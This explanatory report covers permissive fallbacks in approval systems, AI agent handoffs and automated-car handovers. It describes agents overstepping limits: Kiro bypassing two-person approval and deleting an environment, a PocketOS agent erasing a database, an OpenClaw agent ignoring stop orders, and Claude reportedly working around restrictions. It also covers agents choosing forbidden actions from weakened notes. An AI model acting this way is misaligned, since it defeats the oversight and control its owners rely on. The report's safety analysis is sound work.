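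Engineers cannot list everything that might happen in the bay, but a thorough hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accidents, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026). If the robot stops whenever its scanner detects an object within two metres, it will stop for a worker, a dropped tool or a stray dog, even if nobody anticipated a dog. Jaffe and Leveson admit that a complete specification is "large, tedious, and unwieldy", and suggest using hazard analysis to decide which outputs need one. On this site, the decision to cross the line probably justifies all 36 cells, while the robot's choice of route between two storerooms does not.

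## How do permissive fallbacks enter a system unnoticed, and how are they found?

Most permissive fallbacks come from small programming and configuration choices that nobody treats as safety decisions. They go unnoticed because they take effect only when something else has gone wrong, and a system that keeps running appears to be working normally. To find them, engineers have to ask what the system does if an approval or a safety signal never arrives, and then test this by blocking it. Several of the same patterns occur in accidents on ships, on railways and in industrial plants, but they are easier to measure in software agents, because a researcher can crash an agent's database dozens of times without hurting anyone.

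### Seven routes

| Route | Invented example |
|---|---|
| A timeout coded as consent | A payroll program waits an hour for a manager to approve a bonus run. When the hour ends it goes on to the next step, which is payment. |
| An error handler that continues | A clean-up program checks that a backup exists before it erases old files. The check crashes, the program logs a warning, and the erasing starts. |
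| A missing signal read as "all clear" | A greenhouse sprays pesticide unless a sensor reports a person inside. A mouse chews through the sensor cable, so no report ever comes. |
| An old value kept as current | A crane's computer takes the wind speed from a mast. The mast loses power on a calm morning, and the crane works through an afternoon gale. |
| A test bypass left on | A technician testing a lift at night sets a flag that skips the door check. The flag is still on when the office opens. |
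| A permissive factory setting | A warehouse buys robots that ask a supervisor before entering an aisle. As delivered, they go in anyway if the supervisor's tablet is off. |
| A restriction lost when a task is passed on | A night nurse writes "no penicillin until the allergy test is back". The morning summary reads "allergy test pending", and a doctor prescribes penicillin. |

Whoever writes a timeout or an error handler has to decide what the program does when no response arrives. Continuing is often the easy choice because users complain mainly when a program stops, as with the faulty access rules that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

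The greenhouse rule, "if a sensor reports a person, don't spray", is harder to catch in a code review because it sounds sensible. A safer rule would require evidence that the greenhouse is empty, such as a "nobody here" report from every sensor within the last second, so that a chewed cable would stop the spraying.

People add test bypasses and choose factory settings deliberately. The technician had a reason to skip the lift's door check, and the robot's maker may not have wanted a tablet with a flat battery to spoil a demonstration. But the people who later run the lift or the warehouse may never hear of these choices.

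### What agents do when nobody answers

OpenClaw is an open-source software agent that can run commands on its owner's computer. Its *Exec approvals* documentation describes a setting, "askFallback", that determines what happens when a command needs approval but the agent can't reach any approval screen. "Deny" blocks the command, "allowlist" runs it only if it is on a list of permitted commands, and "full" lets it run. In the June 2026 version, the default is "deny".

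The default was different in April 2026, when a copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described a mode without approvals, with askFallback set to "full", as "now the default host behavior". The example settings file on the same page set askFallback to "deny", so someone who read only the example would have wrongly thought that "deny" was the default.

The askFallback setting hardly matters while approval prompts are off, because no command needs a prompt. It starts to matter if a careful owner later turns the prompts on but leaves askFallback at "full". Under the documented rules, each command then waits for a click while the approval screen is reachable, but runs without approval when it isn't, such as when the owner shuts the laptop that shows it. The owner has seen the prompts work and has little reason to suspect this.

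An approval screen can also be reachable when nobody is watching it, and that case needs its own rule. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.8* (2026), the official record of vulnerability CVE-2026-42423, describes a since-fixed flaw in which an approval timeout allowed commands to run without the explicit approval they should have needed.

According to *Handle approvals and user input*, in the developer toolkit from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the agent pauses until the developer's program returns an answer, and it can stay paused indefinitely. If the wait is likely to be long, the program can exit and resume later. The sample code treats any reply other than "y" as a refusal, including an empty one, which is the reverse of what the invented electricity supplier's program did.

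An unlimited wait is restrictive, but somebody still has to find out that the agent is waiting. The documentation suggests sending a notification by Slack or email. The developer also writes the function that returns the answer, and nothing prevents them from adding a ten-minute timer that returns "allow".

The toolkit also lets users save a rule when they approve an action, so that matching actions skip the prompt in future. This is convenient and probably reduces careless clicking, but the rule can become a bypass left on if it is still in force a year later.

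### Breaking an approval service on purpose

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured what happens when parts of an approval system called Oathpost fail. When an agent proposes an action, Oathpost's decision service compares it with the organisation's policy, writes its decision to a log, and only then returns the decision. If it can't write the record, it returns an error instead.

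A setting for the agent's role determines what happens next. Under "closed", the software on the agent's side blocks the action. Under "open_with_alert", it lets the action run and records that no decision arrived. Oathpost ships with the open setting, although its documentation recommends "closed" for roles that must obey the policy. If an organisation writes strict rules but doesn't change this setting, the rules apply only while the service is working.

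Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault into the service and the programs it depends on. The faults included crashes, freezes, a cut network, a slow database and full storage. Shaw tested each fault in five 75-second runs and added five fault-free runs, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Most faults began after 20 seconds and ended after 40. The service returned 125,112 decisions and 29,166 errors, and 1,668 requests got no answer.

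A separate program compared the log with the decisions each client had received. Every decision received was in the log exactly once, and every decision in the log had been requested.

Shaw repeated the database crash with a faster setting to show that the comparison could detect a loss. Under this setting, the database reports a record as saved before it has reached the disk. Seven decisions disappeared over five runs, at least one in each. The log still passed its tamper check every time, because the missing entries were the newest and the rest of the chain was intact. With that setting, an agent could act on a permission that leaves no trace, and an auditor would see nothing wrong.

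These runs tested the records. A smaller experiment used Oathpost's own client software and three of the faults to test whether actions actually ran. The table totals the runs with faults.

| Role | Setting | Calls | Refused | Ran without a decision in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must obey the policy | Closed | 6,163 | 364 | 0 |
| Policy only records violations | Open | 5,647 | 0 | 168 |

The closed setting worked as intended, and no call ran without a recorded permission. The 168 calls in the other row would have run anyway, because the policy for that role records violations without blocking them. Shaw did not test the riskiest combination, a role that must obey the policy but still has the shipped setting. Under the product's rules, such a role would carry out forbidden actions during an outage. Among roles that must obey the policy, Shaw makes claims only about those set to "closed".

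Overload should have the same effect as a crash. Each worker process of the service accepts up to 64 requests at a time and answers any more with an error, which the client treats as an outage. On the test machine, the service began turning requests away when one customer sent about 80 a second. If the role uses the shipped setting, the actions in those requests would then run unchecked, much like the cash machines of the overloaded Australian bank. This follows from the settings, but Shaw did not measure it.

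Oathpost also deliberately treats a missing signal as "all clear". It counts an agent's recent actions in a temporary store, so that a policy can limit, for example, the number of refunds per hour. If the store fails, the service treats the counts as zero, unless the role both obeys the policy and is set to "closed". It records the affected rules as "not evaluated" instead of "passed", which happened 2,118 times in the tests. Anyone who reads the log can see the fallback, but only afterwards.

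The absence of failures in 155,946 requests is weaker evidence than it seems, because losses are likely only around the time of a fault, and most kinds of fault occurred only five times. If a kind of fault caused a loss 45 percent of the time, five runs in a row would still be clean about one time in 20. Shaw makes a similar point and lists other limits. All the tests ran on one laptop with one fault at a time, none simulated a power cut, and Shaw wrote both Oathpost and the program that checked it. The workload also included no action that the policy would have refused to an obedient role, so the experiment doesn't show that refusals survive a fault.

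The log also doesn't reliably show what agents did. In the 70 runs, 4,548 decisions came back after the client's two-second deadline. Under "closed", the client would already have refused the action, and the log would show permission for an action that never happened.

### How a restriction weakens between agents

Agents often work in a chain, each reading a note from the one before. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a restriction survives being passed on this way. In one task, an agent has to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewing agent with access to all the records identifies the problem, and a second agent writes a note. A third agent reads the note, but not the full policy, and chooses an action from a list.

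The experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewer had spotted the restriction and nobody granted the missing approval, so any change in the restriction came from the note. The table shows seven of the 14 conditions.

| How the note treated the restriction | Restriction weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
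| Shortened it but kept fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited a similar past case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The weakened notes often still mentioned the missing approval. In the supplier example, the note described it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the last agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary. Searching the notes for the word "approval" would not have shown that they had been weakened.

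Repeated shortening damaged the most notes, but letting the next agent decide whether to check the approval led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. Agents may be cautious when a note has lost its details but read "check the approval if you think it necessary" as permission, though the experiment can't show whether this is the reason.

Sun and colleagues then tried two remedies on 64 notes, giving each note to two different executing models. With the original notes, the models chose the forbidden action in 85.2 percent of cases. When the researchers added the stop status, the missing condition, the person responsible and a safe alternative, the figure fell to zero. The stop status mattered most. In a related test, adding it alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4 percent.

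The other remedy was to tell the executing model to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6 percent, but the notes were as bad as before, so the next agent to read one without that instruction would have been no better protected. A test of only the final action would not detect the bad notes.

The percentages do not measure how often agents lose restrictions in real work. The researchers chose framings that might weaken a restriction, and they told the executing models to trust the note and not to let mere caveats stop them, which must have raised the rate of forbidden actions. The tasks were artificial, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions. However, one smaller comparison included what the researchers call a normal handoff. It weakened the restriction in all 48 episodes, and 54.2 percent of them ended in a forbidden action.

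### What 695 incidents show

Experiments do not show whether such failures happen in ordinary use. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure between agents and people. The agent led the work in 242 incidents, while a person took part in each step in the rest.

Wang and colleagues describe several ways an approval step can fail. The agent can skip it, the step can be missing for the one operation that matters, or the person can start approving everything out of habit. An agent can also inherit the authority of the person the step was supposed to involve. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. Changes to the live system normally needed approval from two people, but the inherited access let Kiro bypass this. It deleted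 and rebuilt the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

Access can also be wider than anyone realises. A coding agent at the company PocketOS used an access key issued for managing internet domains. The key could also delete live data, and the agent erased the company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. Microsoft's Copilot treated old values as current, and continued to return stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

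In 42 incidents, somebody tried to stop the agent or pass control to a person and failed. A Meta employee saw an OpenClaw agent deleting her email and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200 messages. In another 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had time to act, and the agent was leading the work in 54 of those. A block helps only if the agent accepts it, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

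These counts don't measure how common a failure is, because the databases contain only what journalists and others chose to report. The search also missed an estimated 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. That estimate comes from a check of 280 of the records the search had passed over, 23 of which belonged in the study. More importantly, neither database records whether an approval step existed or how many actions the agent took after the last human input, so we can't tell how many of the 695 incidents involved a permissive fallback.

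### Hazard analysis

A permissive fallback takes the least work to find before anyone has built it. Analysts can look for one at that stage using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Leveson developed. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they then ask what happens if it is missing, is given when it is unsafe, comes too early or too late, stops too soon, or lasts too long. For the electricity supplier, the questions would include "What if the engineer's refusal arrives after the timer has run out?" and "What if no reply arrives at all?"

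Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One concern was that if monitoring takes 30 minutes to raise a flag, a correct order to stop may arrive long after the agent has changed the code.

They also looked for controls that nobody had been assigned to operate. The public documents named someone who could widen a system's use before an audit was complete, but nobody with the authority to pause or restrict a system. The paper acknowledges that such a person may well exist inside the companies. But if nobody has the job of stopping the work, it continues by default, which amounts to a permissive fallback in the organisation.

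Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts working from the same documents to draw different diagrams and find different hazards. The method examines the intended design, so it can't reveal a bypass flag that a technician forgot to remove.

### Model checking

A model checker would find the faulty row in the building-site robot's table within seconds and print the sequence of events that leads to the forbidden entry. Engineers can rerun it after every change to the table, which is when a permissive row is most likely to be added unnoticed.

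The checker examines a model, though, not the real robot at the site. Suppose the model includes the event "link lost for two seconds", but the actual radio software repeats the last message whenever reception drops. The robot would never register a lost link. Because the model doesn't include the repeated messages, the checker would correctly report that the model is safe, even if the robot is not. The checker also tests only the conditions that somebody wrote down, so the faulty row would pass if nobody wrote that an approval must belong to the current request.

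### Fault injection

Fault injection tests the real software by breaking something on purpose, as Shaw did. Ordinary trials are a poor substitute because they seldom reach the faulty branch. The site robot uses its faulty row only about once every ten days, so a five-day trial has a 61 percent chance of missing it. Even if the trial does reach the row, the robot may enter an empty bay, and everybody will think the trial went well. An engineer who pulls out the aerial during a request reaches the same branch in the first minute.

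Test results have to include what the system did as well as whether it recovered, because a program that continues through every fault will score very well on availability even if it acts without permission. Testers need an independent record of which actions ran, to compare with the permissions people gave. They also need to plant a known failure, as Shaw did with the faster database setting, to check that the comparison would reveal it.

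Fault injection misses any fault or combination of faults that nobody thought to inject. It can also trigger only part of a problem. In one of Shaw's runs, the database saved a decision but crashed before confirming it, so the client received an error. Shaw concluded from reading the code that a retry could have recorded the same action twice. The test client never retried, so the run counted as clean.

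### Tests with the operator absent

When an operator doesn't answer an approval request, the software may follow a different branch from the one it follows after a crash, because the network and screen still work and the message has arrived. To test this branch, testers choose a harmless action that needs approval, such as deleting an empty test record, and arrange for nobody to respond. They wait until the last deadline has passed and check whether the record is still there. Then they send an approval to see whether a late answer revives the request.

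Testers should send requests to the real list of recipients and repeat the test at night and during a holiday, because a request that reaches three people on a Tuesday morning may reach only a disconnected phone on a Sunday. Testing only a copy of the system would miss these failures, since copies often have their own contact lists and sometimes approve everything automatically to save testers time.

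Such a test shows what the system does when one kind of request goes unanswered on one day. It does not show what happens when the operator is present but distracted and approves without reading. If the staff know about the test, it also provides little evidence of how quickly they would notice a real request.

### Audits of effective settings

A system's manual may describe one default, its settings file another, and a user's saved rule may override both. An audit therefore has to establish which setting applies. One OpenClaw command shows the policy the owner requested, the policies on the machine that will run the agent's commands, and the result of combining them. The stricter policy normally applies. A second command summarizes the policy for the local machine only. If the agent runs its commands on another computer, the summary shows that the other computer manages the policy, so the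 auditor has to query that computer as well.

Oathpost needs a similar check in both the central service and the agent's client, because the client keeps its own copy of the setting that determines whether a role fails open or closed. An auditor who checks only the central service could miss an outdated copy in the client.

A settings audit is the best way to find a permissive factory default because it is quick and can cover every machine. It should also list saved approvals and temporary exceptions, with an owner and an expiry date for each. But it can't reveal a fallback written directly into the code, since no setting controls it, or show whether the software applies the settings it displays.

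## What do crashes of automated cars show about handover?

In the best-documented crashes of automated cars, the car warned the person too late or not at all. The first alert in Tempe, Arizona, sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. In Mountain View, California, the car gave no alert as it left its lane. In Anhui, China, the driver took over about a second after a warning and still hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h. The people in the first two cars were also distracted, and an attentive driver could probably have prevented both crashes.

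### Tempe: one second without braking or warning

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automation, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table draws on the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

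| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle"; predicted path clear of the car | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", still clear of the car | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
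| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; one-second hold on braking begins, with no alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits the woman at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not tell that the woman was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing this way.

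Uber called the one-second hold "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber used the hold because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During the hold, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car applied it. Otherwise the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

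The software therefore did what its designers had specified. For that second it used a permissive fallback, in which the car carried on while it waited for a person to act. Uber knew about the rule, but in practice it was hidden from the operator, who was the only person who could act and couldn't see when it took effect.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would probably have hit the woman much more slowly if it had braked as hard as it could from the start of the hold. At that point it was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 27 metres to stop at the permitted 7 metres per second squared. Police tests showed that the car could brake on that road at an average of about 9 metres per second squared (0.92 g), which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a few tenths of a second to build up force,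 so it would probably still have hit her.

Sounding the alert at the start of the hold would have helped far less. When the automation disengaged with an alert about 19 minutes earlier, the same operator took three seconds to take manual control. That is fairly quick compared with the driving experiments, but it is more than twice the 1.2 seconds that remained when the software recognised the emergency, so only automatic braking could have worked by then.

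The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on the road.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut from two operators per car to one.

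Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's automation was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results would probably have been worse.

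After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo systems on, phased out the hold, and let its own software brake even when that could only reduce the force of a collision. It put a second operator back in each car. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to their supervisor.

### Mountain View: no warning at all

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, drove into the end of a concrete barrier on a motorway in Mountain View. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds from the car's data.

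Until six seconds before impact, the Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph. At 5.9 seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left into the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit lane. At 3.9 seconds, the car was fully inside the triangle and its sensors no longer detected a vehicle ahead. The driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph, so the car sped up from 62 mph. It hit a damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph. The driver did not brake or steer, and later died in hospital.

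The car gave no warning that it had left its lane. Its collision warning and emergency braking did not activate either, because they were designed to recognise vehicles, not roadside equipment. US government tests at the time also used only vehicle-shaped targets, at speeds of up to 45 mph.

This was a silent failure, and the acceleration made it worse. The cruise control treated the absence of a car ahead as a clear road, much as the invented greenhouse sprayed when its sensor cable was cut. That rule is sensible while the car is in a lane, because the car ahead has usually moved over or pulled away. In this crash, no car was ahead because the Tesla itself had left the lane.

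The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autopilot steered left. The lane markings were worn, and the sun was shining towards the camera. Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost track of the lane for a moment or detected a stronger line on the left. A human driver could easily have seen the markings.

Autopilot had an escalation procedure, but its timer measured how long the driver's hands had been off the wheel. When the car was following another on that kind of road, the first visual alert came after three minutes without detectable force on the wheel. A sound followed 15 seconds later and another after ten more seconds. If the driver did not respond within another five seconds, the car switched on its hazard lights and stopped in its lane. The whole sequence took three and a half minutes, while the fatal crash came less than six seconds after the steering error began.

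The three-minute interval did little harm for most of a journey, which probably made it seem acceptable. The system detected no force on the wheel for about a third of the time Autopilot was active on that trip. In the last 19 minutes, it issued two visual alerts, one of which was followed by a sound.

A mobile game was open on the driver's phone, and the data traffic matched active play, though the records could not show whether he was holding the phone. He had nearly six seconds to react and a clear view. In experiments, most drivers act within that time after a takeover request, but he received no request. The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering and to the driver's failure to respond, which it said was probably due to the game and too much trust in the system. It also criticised Tesla's monitoring of drivers.

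In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate hands-off alert for cases where the software detects unusual lane lines, or finds no valid lane and no vehicle ahead. The warning therefore depends on the hazard as well as on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. Nobody knows whether the alert would have prevented this crash.

### Anhui: a fast takeover that came too late

The Xiaomi crash is the only one of the three in which the car prompted the driver to intervene and the driver responded before impact. On 29 March 2025, three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks in Anhui province. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 motorway system unrelated to Tesla's product. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) gives the times that Xiaomi released.

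| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver switches the system on; the car is travelling at 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | System warns of an obstacle and begins to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes control, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and applies the brake at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Driver turns the wheel 1 degree right and applies the brake at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier; last known speed about 97 km/h |

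The driver took over about one second after the warning, faster than the average in the driving experiments. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, concludes that the system and the driver both failed to detect and react to the obstacle in time. That seems harsh on her reaction after the warning, although she should have been watching the road before it.

She responded quickly but with poor control. According to KrASIA, hard braking usually takes at least 60 percent pressure. An engineer interviewed for the article called such a sharp turn at that speed extremely dangerous. Gold and colleagues saw similarly abrupt manoeuvres in their simulator.

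Published accounts give two or three seconds between the warning and the crash, but the timestamps are in whole seconds and allow for about two to four. That range is too wide to show whether a driver could have stopped in time. If the impact came four seconds after the warning, the barrier was roughly 115 metres away when the warning came, and a driver who began to brake hard after one second, at 8 metres per second squared, could have stopped within about 97 metres. If it came after two seconds, the barrier was only about 60 metres away and the same driver would have hit it at more than 80 km/h.

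The car had already issued alerts about the driver's attention. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) reports Xiaomi's account that she had been slightly distracted, with her hands off the wheel for an unknown part of the eight minutes before the crash. It also cites Chinese guidelines from September 2024 that suggest at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control, whereas this car gave her at most four seconds before the crash.

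Automatic emergency braking did not engage. Xiaomi said the system did not support that kind of obstacle, which Gizmochina identifies as a water-filled barrier. KrASIA was less sure and mentions cones and a concrete divider as other possibilities. Engineers told KrASIA that camera-based systems of this type detect objects up to about 100 metres ahead on a motorway, but much less reliably beyond 60. At 116 km/h, a car covers 60 metres in 1.9 seconds. A system with so short a range cannot rely on a human takeover at that speed, even if the driver is attentive, unless the driver sees the obstacle before the system does.

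Almost all of this account comes from Xiaomi's own data. The company gave its records to the police, and the case was still open when Shen described the local inquiry in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. No public reconstruction of this crash is as detailed as the NTSB's reconstructions of the two American crashes, so the sequence of events is less certain.

In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 standard SU7s, which Xiaomi would fix with a software update. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* describes the defect as a weakness in recognising, warning of and handling certain extreme situations. According to Claims Journal's *Xiaomi to Deploy Driver-Assist Fix for Some 40% of SU7 EVs* (2025), the regulator warned of a higher risk of collision if drivers did not retake control. An earlier warning would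 give drivers more time to do so, but the car cannot warn them of obstacles that its sensors still miss.

### The US investigation of Autopilot

The US regulator NHTSA looked for patterns across many Tesla crashes in investigation EA22-002, which began with cars on Autopilot that had hit emergency vehicles and road-maintenance trucks. According to Fortune (2022), Autopilot gave up control an average of less than one second before impact in 16 such crashes. Most of the cars issued a collision warning just before impact, and emergency braking at least slowed about half of them.

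NHTSA counted these crashes as Autopilot crashes even though the system switched off less than a second before impact. Switching off therefore didn't keep the crashes from counting against the system, which some people might suspect was the purpose. More importantly, no driver can do much in less than a second, so a record that lists the driver as in control at the moment of impact may be correct but misleading.

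The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that the emergency vehicles were visible in onboard footage for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes with suitable data, the drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, although the cars had registered hands on the wheel. Nine of those 11 cars gave no attention alert until the final minute, and four of them gave none at all. The hands-on-wheel check therefore passed drivers who were not responding to the road.

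For its final analysis, NHTSA examined 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. These included 165 in which another vehicle was at fault and 131 that analysts could not classify. The remaining 467 fell into three categories.

| Category | Crashes |
|---|---|
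| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path | 211 |
| Car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |
| Car left the road where tyres had little grip, such as on wet surfaces | 145 |

According to the definition InsideEVs quotes, the first category includes only crashes in which an attentive driver would have had adequate time to respond. These 211 crashes are therefore evidence of failed supervision, and they exclude cases where the car left the driver too little time. A crash like the one in Anhui might not have qualified, even if the car had been using Autopilot.

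In the 111 accidental disengagements, the driver started a handover without meaning to. A driver who nudges the wheel hard enough to end automatic steering may believe the car is still steering itself around the bend. Regulation 157's conditions for switching off are meant to prevent this in Level 3 cars.

Deseret News' *Tesla recalls nearly every one of its vehicles on U.S. roads* (December 2023) reports that NHTSA narrowed the 956 crashes to 322, including frontal impacts and possible accidental disengagements. The first two rows of the table add up to 322, so the later figure of 467 appears to be the same set plus the crashes on slippery roads. Neither figure is a count of crashes that Autopilot caused.

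Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles that month and updated their software. NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 after finding a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. At the same time, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, as autoevolution's *NHTSA opens recall query into Tesla Autopilot safety concerns following software update* reported.

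Crashes involving inattentive drivers have continued. In October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove past road flares and cones and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that the driver told police he had been asleep while using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. If his account is true, the car's monitoring either failed to detect that he was asleep or detected it and did not stop the car in time. The police were still investigating, and his account could help him legally.

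### When the driver overrides the system

A person can also start a handover. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, July 2026) reports that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA was also investigating the crash.

Pressing the accelerator has different effects in different automated cars. In Uber's test vehicle, it switched the automation off at once. In the Tesla of the Mountain View crash, a driver could press it to exceed Autopilot's speed limit, and the car would slow down again when the driver let go. While pressing it, the driver controls the speed, but the car may still be steering. Inagaki would call this sharing control, and it can cause confusion about whether the driver or the car will brake.

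Letting drivers override the automation is useful, for example when they need to get out of the way of a lorry. But a driver who presses the wrong pedal, or who dozes off and lets a foot slip, gives the car the same signal. So when investigators find that the driver overrode the system, they know which input prevailed, but not what the driver intended or whether the car made clear which functions were still working.

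### Hands-free and add-on systems

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways while a camera monitors their eyes. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise. One car hit a stationary vehicle in San Antonio, Texas, and the other hit stationary vehicles in Philadelphia. Both crashes happened at night, and they killed three people in total.

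An eye camera should provide better evidence of attention than pressure on the steering wheel, because the drivers in the NHTSA crashes could apply that pressure without responding to the road. But the camera can't detect whether a driver who is facing forward has understood that the lights ahead belong to a stopped car. Hands-free drivers also need time to reach for the wheel, although this is usually the smaller part of the takeover time.

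Comma.ai's openpilot software adds driver assistance to other companies' cars. An inquiry that began in September 2026 covers five crashes and three deaths, but these counts are not enough to establish a cause or a rate. An add-on raises the question of which system has priority over the brakes and which of the car's original safeguards remain active. Uber and Volvo answered that question badly in Tempe. Owners of cars with openpilot would need the answer for their own model, because the add-on and the car come from different companies.

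### Does removing the driver make cars safer?

Waymo's Level 4 robotaxis never hand control to a driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the robotaxis' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and years. All three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that car insurers fund.

The researchers first had to make the two sets of records comparable, because US rules require companies to report even trivial incidents with automated cars, while the figures for human drivers come from police reports. They read the descriptions of the automated cars' incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The Level 4 incidents included other companies' cars and cars with a person at the wheel. Only 22 percent of these incidents met or possibly met this standard.

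Driverless Waymo cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. These differences are probably too large to be explained by a few misjudged descriptions.

But the study compares two complete transport systems, which differ in more than whether a driver serves as a fallback. Waymo's cars differ from the average private car in their sensors, software, maintenance and choice of routes, and alcohol and texting don't impair their driving. The human group includes teenagers, tired commuters and people in 20-year-old cars without emergency braking. The 68 percent therefore can't be attributed to removing the driver as a fallback.

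The figure for being hit from behind illustrates the problem, because such crashes depend largely on the driver behind, who is usually a human in both groups. Waymo's cars may brake more smoothly and so be easier to follow, or they may drive more of their miles on roads or at times of day where such crashes are rarer. Matching by area does not remove every difference in roads and times of day.

To isolate the effect of the fallback driver, researchers would need to run the same car and software on the same routes, with a person responsible for taking over on some trips and nobody on others. A comparison with Waymo's supervised test cars would be unfair if those cars ran newer software or drove on harder streets. Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the driverless cars they studied.

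The results show that a car without a human fallback can have a low crash rate if its makers design it to operate alone. They are not evidence that a Level 2 car would be safer if its driver stopped supervising. They also exclude cases where a robotaxi stops in a live lane but isn't hit.

### What crash reports leave out

Successful takeovers rarely appear in public records. The Tempe operator's three-second response is known only because investigators reviewed the whole trip after a fatal crash 19 minutes later. If drivers take over successfully 10,000 times for every crash, looking only at crashes will make human supervision seem useless and won't show how often drivers have to intervene.

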